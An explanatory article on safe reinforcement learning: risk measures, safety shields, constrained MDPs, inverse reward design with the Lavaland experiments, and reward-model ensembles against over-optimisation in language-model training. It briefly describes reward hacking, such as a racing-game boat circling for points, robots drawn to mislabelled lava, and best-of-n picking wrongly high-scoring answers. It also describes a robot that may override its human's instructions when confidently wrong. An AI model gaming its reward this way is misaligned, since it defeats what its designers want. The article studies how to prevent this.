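# Risk-averse reward learning and safety shields in reinforcement learning

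## Reinforcement learning, uncertain rewards and unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent receives the reward as a number after each action, and a designer usually writes the rule that calculates it. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and driving systems, and more recently to adjust language models.

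A reinforcement learning agent can cause harm in two ways. The designer may write a reward that leaves out something people care about, so the agent can earn a high reward while doing damage. The agent may also do damage while it is still trying actions to see what reward they earn. Risk-averse reward learning makes the agent cautious wherever it is unsure what people want or how the world will respond. A safety shield is a separate component that sits between the agent and the world and blocks actions that are too risky.

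### A robot, a plank and a bridge

Suppose a small robot carries parcels from a house to a garden shed on the other side of a ditch. The direct route crosses the ditch on a plank, and there is a solid bridge farther down.

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the robot's positions), a set of actions (its moves), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

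The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a robot gains by reaching the reward sooner. The quantity 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the process ends at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a robot with a γ of 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead and gives practically no weight to an accident that its present move will cause a minute from now.

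If the designer knew all the probabilities and rewards, and the garden were small enough, a computer could calculate the best policy. Usually nobody knows them, so the robot has to explore. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two actions and ε at 0.1, a robot that has learned which action is better still chooses the worse one 5% of the time, unless the designer lowers ε over time. If one plank crossing in twenty ends in the ditch, a robot that has learned to prefer the bridge will still fall in on about one trip in 400. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this unsafe exploration prompted research on shields.

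The robot can also keep track of its uncertainty. Suppose the plank is either firm, with a 1% chance of a fall at each crossing, or loose, with a 9% chance, and the robot starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. After each crossing, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new probabilities are called the posterior. One dry crossing lowers the probability of "loose" from 50% to 48%, and twenty in a row lower it to about 16%, but a single fall at the first crossing raises it to 90%. The robot therefore learns more from a fall than from a dry crossing, which makes it harder to learn safely.

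### Three things to be unsure about

A 5% chance of disaster can describe different situations. In one, the designer knows the plank well, and it is slippery enough that one crossing in twenty goes wrong. This is uncertainty over outcomes in a known world, and more experience does not reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates this with a biased coin. Each flip improves the estimate of how often the coin lands heads, but the next flip is still as random as before.

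The plank may instead be the firm-or-loose one, which is equally likely to have a 1% or a 9% chance of causing a fall. For a single crossing, the overall chance is 5%, the same as for the slippery plank. Over a hundred crossings, however, the slippery plank will cause around five falls, while the firm-or-loose plank will cause either around one or around nine. This is uncertainty about how the world works. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls it epistemic or parametric uncertainty, and calls the slippery plank's kind aleatoric or internal uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data comes in.

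The robot may also be unsure what its reward should be. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the function that the designer wrote down. Suppose the plank is sound but the short route runs over a flower bed, and the designer never thought about flower beds. If the robot assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that flattened flowers are a disaster, it faces mathematically the same gamble as before. Repeated crossings won't resolve the uncertainty, because the robot can't observe the true reward in the garden, so the evidence has to come from people. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists demonstrations, preferences between demonstrations, and the proxy reward as sources of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward,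 not as its definition. A shield that guards against falls won't protect the flowers unless somebody has marked the flower bed as off limits.

### Averages, worst cases and the worst share

Action A, the plank, gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Action B, the bridge, always gives 3. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For A that is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, against 3 for B, so an agent that maximises expected value takes the plank. If the numbers are right and the robot makes thousands of trips, this choice is hard to fault, because the average already accounts for the falls. The choice is harder to justify if there is only one robot, or if the 5% is a guess.

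One alternative is to judge each action by its worst outcome. That gives −100 for the plank and 3 for the bridge, so the robot takes the bridge. It would do the same if the chance of a fall were one in a billion, so few designers want this rule in its raw form. Worst-case planning more often means taking the worst case over hypotheses. The agent calculates each plan's average value under each hypothesis, then chooses the plan whose lowest average is highest. The plank is worth 8.9 on average if it is firm and 0.1 if it is loose. The lower figure is below 3, so the robot again takes the bridge. The result depends heavily on which hypotheses are in the set, since one far-fetched hypothesis can rule out almost any plan.

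Conditional value at risk lies between the mean and the worst case. It is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, and the designer chooses the fraction. In the worst tenth of A's outcomes, half are falls at −100 and half are ordinary crossings at 10, so the average is −45. The worst tenth of B's outcomes averages 3, so a risk-averse agent picks B.

*Burning RED* (2024) defines the measure as the average of the quantiles from zero up to the chosen share, which gives −45 in the garden example. A common paraphrase, the mean of all outcomes at or below the cut-off, matches this definition only when the distribution has no jump at the cut-off. In the garden, the cut-off for the worst tenth is 10 and every outcome is at or below 10, so the paraphrase gives the plain mean of 4.5.

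The smaller the share, the more risk-averse the agent. For the plank, the measure equals the worst outcome, −100, at a share of 5% or less, rises to −1 at 50%, and equals the mean at 100%. The plank scores higher than the bridge only when the share is above about 79%, so even a mildly risk-averse agent avoids the plank. The same measure can be used when the reward itself is uncertain. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies conditional value at risk to a probability distribution over reward functions and balances it against expected return. Its method did better overall than either pure worst-case planning or ignoring risk.

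### Safety as a limit on probability

Expected value and conditional value at risk both measure a fall and a delivered parcel on the same scale, so a large enough reward can outweigh the risk of falling. A different approach marks certain states as unsafe, such as the bottom of the ditch, and limits the probability of ever reaching one, called a reachability probability. The highest probability the designer will accept is the risk limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe if it stays within that limit from the starting state. The limit covers the whole run, so ten crossings with a 0.5% risk each count as a total risk of nearly 5%.

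A shield enforces safety while the agent is running by checking each action the agent chooses and blocking or replacing those it judges unsafe. Heck and colleagues define it as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice and returns either the same choice or a different one. It works the same way whatever policy the agent follows. The earliest shields allowed no risk, so they would block the plank for any chance of a fall. A shield with a 1% risk limit on each crossing would also block the plank, because the chance of a fall is 5%. The shield must either calculate that 5% from a model of the garden or rely on an estimate.

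The difference from risk aversion shows when the reward for a quick delivery goes up from 10 to 1,000.

| Rule | Plank pays 10 | Plank pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.5: plank | 945: plank |
| Average over the worst tenth | −45: bridge | 450: plank |
| Worst outcome | −100: bridge | −100: bridge |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 5% risk: plank blocked | 5% risk: plank blocked |

Many designers try to prevent accidents such as the fall by adding a penalty for them to the reward. In the garden, any extra penalty above 30 per fall is enough to make the robot take the bridge. If the reward for the quick delivery is 20 instead of 10, the penalty has to exceed 220. The right penalty depends on everything else in the reward, and the designer has to find it before knowing how the robot will behave.

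Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate squatting while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres off the ground. With the right penalty weight, a standard learning algorithm that penalised violations was about as safe as their own method, which constrains an expected cost, and performed about as well. But the right weight varied considerably with the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties for a small drone that had to dodge obstacles, training became unstable. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight automatically during training and often work well in practice, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that these methods cannot guarantee that the agent is safe at any given time.

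The other common approach is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost signal alongside the ordinary MDP's reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the approach's popularity to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward.

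Policies with the same expected cost can have very different probabilities of failure, though. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the ditch. If it falls in on one run in a hundred and stays there for fifty steps, its policy has an expected cost of 0.5 per run. A policy under which it falls in on every second run and climbs out after one step has the same expected cost. Both policies satisfy a threshold of 0.5, although the probability of falling in is 1% under the first and 50% under the second.

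Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A designer can therefore keep the risk within 1% by keeping that expected number within 0.01, but this also rules out the policy with the fifty-step accidents, even though its risk is 1%. Discounting weakens the bound because late accidents count for less. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula by which a discounted cost limit meant to keep the risk within 1% guarantees only about 1.7% over a run of 101 steps with γ at 0.99. They used such a limit anyway because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly. They suspect a signal that only indicates whether the whole run stayed safe is too sparse to learn from.

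A limit on a whole policy also lets the agent sometimes take actions that a limit on single actions would forbid. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, give a small constrained MDP in which the best permitted policy chooses between a costly action and a harmless one with equal probability, which exactly meets an average-cost limit of 0.5. A classic shield would block the costly action and so rule out that policy. In the garden, if a run is a single trip, the robot can take the plank on one trip in five and the bridge otherwise. Its overall risk is then exactly 1%, and its average payoff is 3.3 instead of 3. Whether this counts as safe is open to dispute, because each trip over the plank still carries a 5% risk, and the plank is no safer on those trips than on the others.

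Any method of either kind can be judged by what someone must know beforehand, what it guarantees, and how much performance is lost. The garden shield requires the 5% and the list of unsafe states, while a risk-averse agent needs a set of hypotheses that includes the true one or something close to it. A guarantee may cover training or only the finished policy, and it may hold for certain, with high probability, or only on average. With the shield, the robot loses 1.5 per trip compared with taking the plank every time, and 0.3 compared with the best policy that keeps the overall risk to 1%.

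## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

Caution will make the garden robot spare the flower bed only if, under one of its hypotheses, flattening flowers is harmful, and a designer who overlooked the flowers won't have supplied that hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a way for the agent to work out such hypotheses itself. The agent infers what the true reward might be from the proxy reward and a description of the environment the designer had in mind when writing that reward.

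"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, staying on dirt where possible but crossing grass if the shortcut is worth it. She tests the robot on sites with dirt and grass and adjusts the reward until it behaves well. Later the robot arrives somewhere with lava. The reward Alice wrote, called the proxy, either ignores lava or, if it depends on a terrain detector that was never exposed to lava, gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that maximizes the proxy as written may drive straight into the lava.

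There was no lava at the test sites, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one Alice wrote. Her proxy therefore carries a lot of information about grass and none about lava, and a robot that has a description of the test sites can work this out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that some are not, because the speaker could have said "all".

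### A model of the designer

Rewards in this model are linear. Each trajectory (one complete run of the robot) has a list of numerical features φ, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum w·φ, where w is the list of weights. If dirt has a weight of −1 and grass −3, a run over two dirt cells and one grass cell earns −5. Below, w denotes the true reward's weights and w′ the proxy's.

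Alice doesn't always find the best proxy. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy the better it makes the robot behave at the test sites, as measured by the true reward:

P(w′ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(w′))

Here φ(w′) is the average feature list of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β is the designer rationality. With β at 0, Alice picks proxies at random. With β at 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write a proxy if its behaviour is worth one point more. At very high values she practically always writes the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true rewards:

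P(w | w′) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(w′)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it received the proxy. Z(w) is the normaliser, the sum of exp(β w·φ(v)) over every proxy v Alice could have written.

Suppose the test site has two routes to the target, a dirt path of eight cells and a grass shortcut of four. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1, so the path totals −8. The robot assigns equal probability to grass rewards of −1 and −3 per cell, so the shortcut totals either −4 or −12. Suppose also that Alice had only two proxies to choose from, one that sends the robot down the path and one that sends it over the grass, and that she wrote the one for the path. With a designer rationality of 1, the probability of that choice is 1.8% if the grass reward is −1 and 98.2% if it is −3. The robot's probability that the grass reward is −3 therefore rises from 50% to 98%. If the robot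 assumed that Alice chose less reliably, with a rationality of 0.25, it would rise to only 73%.

Neither route has any lava on it, so Alice would have been just as likely to make the same choice whatever lava's true weight is. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior. Even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero, the robot assigns a true weight of zero the same probability as before.

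### The alternatives Alice turned down

In the example, the path is worth −8 whether grass carries a small or large penalty, so the numerator of the posterior is the same under both hypotheses. Only the normaliser differs, because it includes the shortcut that Alice passed over. The normaliser is also the hard part to calculate, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written to work out how it would have behaved at the test site. This is easy with two proxies, but if the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies, and the robot can calculate the normaliser exactly only in special cases.

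One approximation is to draw a finite sample of proxies and add up their terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the candidate w itself, based on the behaviour Alice would have got by writing down exactly that reward. The example suggests why. If the sample missed the grass proxy, Alice would seem to have had no alternative to the path, and the robot would learn nothing about grass. When the robot tests the hypothesis that crossing grass carries little penalty, adding that hypothesis's own term restores the shortcut as an alternative.

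The formula for this approximation appears in three forms. The extra term is w·φ(w) in one preprint version, exp(w·φ(w)) in the conference version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and exp(β w·φ(w)) in another of their preprint versions. Only the last agrees with the definition of the normaliser at every β. The first must be a misprint, since for cheap grass it gives −4 plus some tiny positive numbers, and a negative normaliser would mean a negative probability.

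The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

where ξ runs over all the trajectories possible at the test site. This borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do at the test site under Alice's proxy, pretends that an expert demonstrated this behaviour β times, and infers the reward from the pretend demonstrations. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen. It no longer has to plan for each of the proxies she might have written.

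### From the posterior to a plan

A robot with a posterior over rewards can still ignore its uncertainty. Because the reward is linear, a route's average value over the sampled rewards equals its value under the average reward. An agent that maximises this average therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average weights. Suppose each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and three samples from the posterior give lava a value of −10, 0 and +1.

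| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +1 | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dirt cells, one lava cell | −13 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −13 |
| Eight dirt cells | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The mean planner crosses the lava, while the worst-case planner goes around it. The mean planner would have made the same choice if all three samples had put lava at −3, leaving no uncertainty about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because averaging ignores this difference in uncertainty, though they regard it as one simple option among several.

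In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that an agent should maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that such an agent values unseen terrain at its prior average, and as far as it knows, lava might be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. A designer who believes that surprises are more often catastrophes than windfalls could build that belief into the prior. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely in both directions wouldn't help, so only bad outcomes should get extra weight. In the lava example, lowering the worst sample from −10 to anything below −16 would make the mean planner avoid the lava too. Hadfield-Menell sees risk aversion as a way to get this behaviour without having to specify the prior in detail.

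I think that is a fair defence of the special planner as a shortcut, but it doesn't refute the expected-utility argument that the planner would be unnecessary with the right prior.

### One worst case, or one for every step

The robot can take the worst sampled reward over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose it has never met lava or ice, and has two sampled reward functions. One gives lava −10 and ice +1, and the other swaps these values. A short route crosses one cell of each, while a detour crosses twelve dirt cells at −1 each. Over the whole route, the short route totals −9 under both samples, which beats the detour's −12, so the robot takes the short route. If it takes the worst sample at each step, lava and ice both count as −10 and the short route totals −20, so it takes the detour. The per-step rule protects against a reward function that matches neither sample, one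 in which lava and ice are both bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, even though it looks overly cautious. They suspect this is because the number of samples is limited. The per-step rule only needs each kind of terrain to be rated badly by some sample, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that rates every kind badly. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and ten samples, and each sample has an independent 50% chance of rating each terrain badly. The per-step rule then covers all five terrains 99.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one sample rates all five badly is only 27%.

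The per-step rule is also easier to compute. It gives each state a fixed reward, the lowest in the sample, so an ordinary planner can find the best route. The minimum over a whole route doesn't split into rewards for single states, so the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP.

### Rewards need a reference point

Worst-case planning has a further complication that doesn't arise with averages. Suppose a robot can go left or right and has two sampled rewards. The upper half of the table shows the inferred values. The lower half shows them after subtracting each sample's value for going right from both options, which makes going right worth zero in every sample.

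| Option | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Left, relative to right | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Right, relative to right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under each sample, the difference between left and right is the same before and after, and left is better by 2.5 on average both times. Yet the worst-case planner goes left in the upper half and right in the lower half. Once the robot measures everything relative to one option, it departs from that option only if another is better under every sample.

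The evidence doesn't determine which zero point is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged, and the same holds for their second approximation. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that the cause took a long time to find. Arbitrary constants in the sampled rewards determined which sample was worst more often than the actual rewards did. The lava example avoids this problem only because all three samples assign dirt the same value.

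The designer doesn't have to anticipate lava, but still has to choose a reference point, which affects what the robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. Setting the value of the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average features from training makes it fall back on whatever resembles its training behaviour. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available in that environment. The training average did best in their comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, where a familiar kind of route was usually still available, and expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

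### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid on which the robot moves in the four compass directions. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that takes the proxy literally with two that use inverse reward design, one for each approximation of the normaliser. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

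In two of the four conditions the robot had features that directly indicate the type of terrain. The side-effect condition follows Alice's story. There is a feature for lava but no lava in training, so the inference leaves that feature's weight uncertain. The other condition models reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Here the robot has two sensors with three features each. Their readings always agree in training, but in the test one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot heads for the lava if its proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target. Since the sensors never disagreed in training, a reward based on the other sensor explains Alice's choice equally well, so the worst-case planner goes to a target that both sensors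 identify as one.

In the other two conditions, the robot can't observe the terrain directly. It sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain, and no single number stands for lava. Alice values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the raw-observation condition, she collects 1,000 examples of these terrains and fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to the rewards. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to distinguish dirt, grass and target, and defines the reward on its output.

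Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and results with raw observations were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported the results in a bar chart without exact values, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine. The chart's scale runs to 0.4 for the conditions with terrain features and to 0.8 for those where the terrain type is hidden.

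All the robots did worse with the classifier. The classifier has to give lava one of its existing labels, and a single lava cell mislabelled as a target is enough to draw the literal robot in. If a map had twenty lava cells and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being mislabelled as a target, the chance of at least one false target would be 88%. Inverse reward design does worse because it uses behaviour on terrain that the classifier has already labelled, and the labels are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour, as well as estimate the uncertainty in that reward. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear, so finding such a reward is much easier.

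The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Inverse Reward Design selects its planning method by comparing candidates on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results in those conditions partly reflect tuning, and the hidden-terrain conditions are the fairer test. Second, the experiment measured only lava contact, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how many extra steps the cautious robot took or how often it reached the target.

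### Gold, missing features and repeated mistakes

Planning for the worst case can make the robot miss a large reward. Suppose the unfamiliar terrain in the route example is a pot of gold, and the three samples value it at −10, 0 and +100. The short route now has a mean value of 27, but its worst case is still −13, so the robot goes around the gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad.

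A second difficulty is that the set of possible rewards has to include something close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those three numbers would rank dirt, grass, lava and target correctly. The posterior would then divide its probability among wrong rewards. Hadfield-Menell described a related result to AXRP. In a repeated game, a person told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot could either obey or do what it inferred the person really wanted. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, since the robot eventually ruled them out. But when the robot lacked features that mattered to the person, it could end up "confidently wrong", and if enough were missing, it might disobey in the first round.

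The prior needs more attention than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give it, and one of their conference reviewers asked what to do about it. For lava, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the robot's caution depends entirely on whether the prior gives a reasonable probability to severe penalties for lava. If the worst sample had been −4 instead of −10, the short route would have been worth −7 at worst, and the worst-case planner would have driven into the lava.

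The method also has to solve planning problems as part of the inference, which is feasible on a small grid but a bottleneck in complex environments. It assumes that the designer's errors are independent, though real designers tend to repeat the same mistake. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a later extension, makes a similar assumption explicit. It lets the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them, and combines the proxies on the assumption that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment.

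In Alice's case, with a designer rationality of 0.25, one proxy led the robot to assign a 73% probability to a grass penalty of 3. Three such proxies from similar sites would raise that probability to 95%. If Alice had misjudged grass in the same way each time, the robot would assign 95% probability to the wrong penalty.

### Asking the designer

If a designer realises that the test site has no lava, the simplest remedy is to add some. Otherwise, the robot can ask the designer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose them.

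In one example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. Her assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise night flights. With inverse reward design, the assistant can detect that her preference about night flights is uncertain, but it can't determine what that preference is. It therefore offers her two reward functions, one that would book a night flight at $6 and one that would book a daytime flight at $8. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference. Neither flight was the best one available in training. The method's advantage comes from asking about second-best options, because a designer who writes a single proxy reveals only which behaviour she likes best. With ten candidate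 proxies, that is one of ten possible answers, while pairwise comparisons could reveal her complete ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million.

The assistant selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would be guessing.

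Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. As few as five small, randomly chosen questions outperformed full inverse reward design. Larger questions did better on the first question, when the best behaviour is still the main thing to learn. Choosing questions for their information gain improved the results substantially. Even when the questions covered only simple linear rewards, the method could infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, which partly answers the objection about linearity. However, all the answers came from a simulated designer that followed the same model of approximate rationality that the inference assumes. The agents also planned with the posterior mean, so the experiments measured how well they learned the reward, not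 how safely they behaved while learning it.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) restores the agent's caution. The agent collects a batch of environments it encounters in deployment, selects a question about five reward functions, and asks the designer to answer it separately for each environment. It updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch. Liampas tested this on twelve-by-twelve grids, again with simulated answers. The earlier method, with one environment and the same way of choosing questions, came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never quite identified the true reward. The batch method identified it in all three main set-ups.

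| Batches planned | Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed to find the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row, the agent asked one question in each of ten environments. Spreading questions across environments seems to help more than asking them all in one, which fits the basic idea that a reward function means little apart from the environment in which somebody judged it. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, as a stand-in for lava, the agent needed about 40 answers. Liampas also tried to save effort by taking one answer for a whole batch, but the posterior never settled on a single reward.

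The risk-averse planners in these experiments either took the worst sampled reward in each state or subtracted the variance of the sampled rewards from their mean. Subtracting the unscaled variance worked best, better than subtracting 100 times the variance. Variance is an odd measure of danger, though. The lava samples of −10, 0 and +1 have a mean of −3 and a variance of about 24.7, so the planner scores lava at −27.7. It would choose terrain with a certain reward of −20 over lava, even though the worst sampled reward for lava is −10. Liampas warns of the extreme version, in which an agent chooses a certainly harmful action over a good one whose value is uncertain.

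More commonly, the cautious agents stayed near the start and ignored the goal, a failing that Liampas calls blindness to success. Early on, they took much safer routes than an agent that maximised the mean, but received much less reward. The gap closed at about the time the mean-maximising agent also became optimal, because by then both knew the true reward. Caution therefore helped only while the agent was still learning, when it also reduced the agent's reward. In the test with new features, the cautious agent's reward initially had almost half the variance of the other agent's.

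### Recent work on unreliable proxies

Research from 2026 still distinguishes the true reward from the proxy but often leaves out the model of the designer at a test site. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as a random variable, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Alice's proxy does depend on an environment, the test site, and the robot uses that dependence to work out that it can't trust the proxy about lava.

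*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to the worst-case planner. It describes the link between proxy and true reward with a single number, their correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in the true reward unexplained. The reference policy partly plays the role of Alice's test site, because the proxy has a track record only where that policy has been. The designer no longer has to supply a list of possible rewards or a figure for her own rationality, but somebody has to supply the correlation, and it doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the true reward in states that the reference policy never visits.

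*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during learning rather than during planning. It measures misalignment as the average gap between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the policy visits, and weakens the learning updates wherever a large gap is likely. If the proxy reward for lava is 0 and the true reward is −10, the gap there is 10. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so it has to estimate where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Alice's robot would have to predict a large gap for lava before anyone had told it that lava was bad.

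## Worst-case scoring with several reward models in language-model training

Alice could write her robot's reward by hand because she could list the kinds of terrain it would meet. Nobody has a formula for scoring answers to arbitrary questions, so developers of language models train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They use its score as the proxy reward. They can train several reward models and compare their scores to find out where the proxy is unreliable.

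### Learning a reward from comparisons

People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers the first with probability

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons with it, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

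Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is the policy, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

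Both methods search for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but the reward model rates it above all the good ones. Best-of-10 will return such an answer for 1% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

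Studying overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead treated one large reward model, the gold model, as the truth and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The curves changed so smoothly with proxy size that the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get.

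### Taking the lowest score

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and three reward models score two answers. Answer A is fluent but wrong, and answer B is plain but correct.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

The mean favours A, and the minimum favours B. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules and a third that penalises disagreement. For reward models R₁ to R_k, the two cautious rules are:

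R_min = min(R₁, …, R_k)

R_var = mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ · variance(R₁, …, R_k)

The designer chooses λ. In the example, B overtakes A once λ exceeds one twelfth. Only the reward is uncertain here, because the next state is the text so far plus the next word. The worst case therefore doesn't need to cover how the world works.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula:

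R = −τ log(mean of exp(−Rᵢ / τ))

When τ is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as τ approaches zero it gives the minimum. A still wins by 5.3 to 5.0 at τ = 10, but loses by 2.1 to 4.7 at τ = 1. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ) exactly matches the formula if the scores follow a normal distribution. A's scores don't, so the penalty lowers A's score too much, as it did for lava. In the table it puts A at −0.3, below its lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores could justify such a value.

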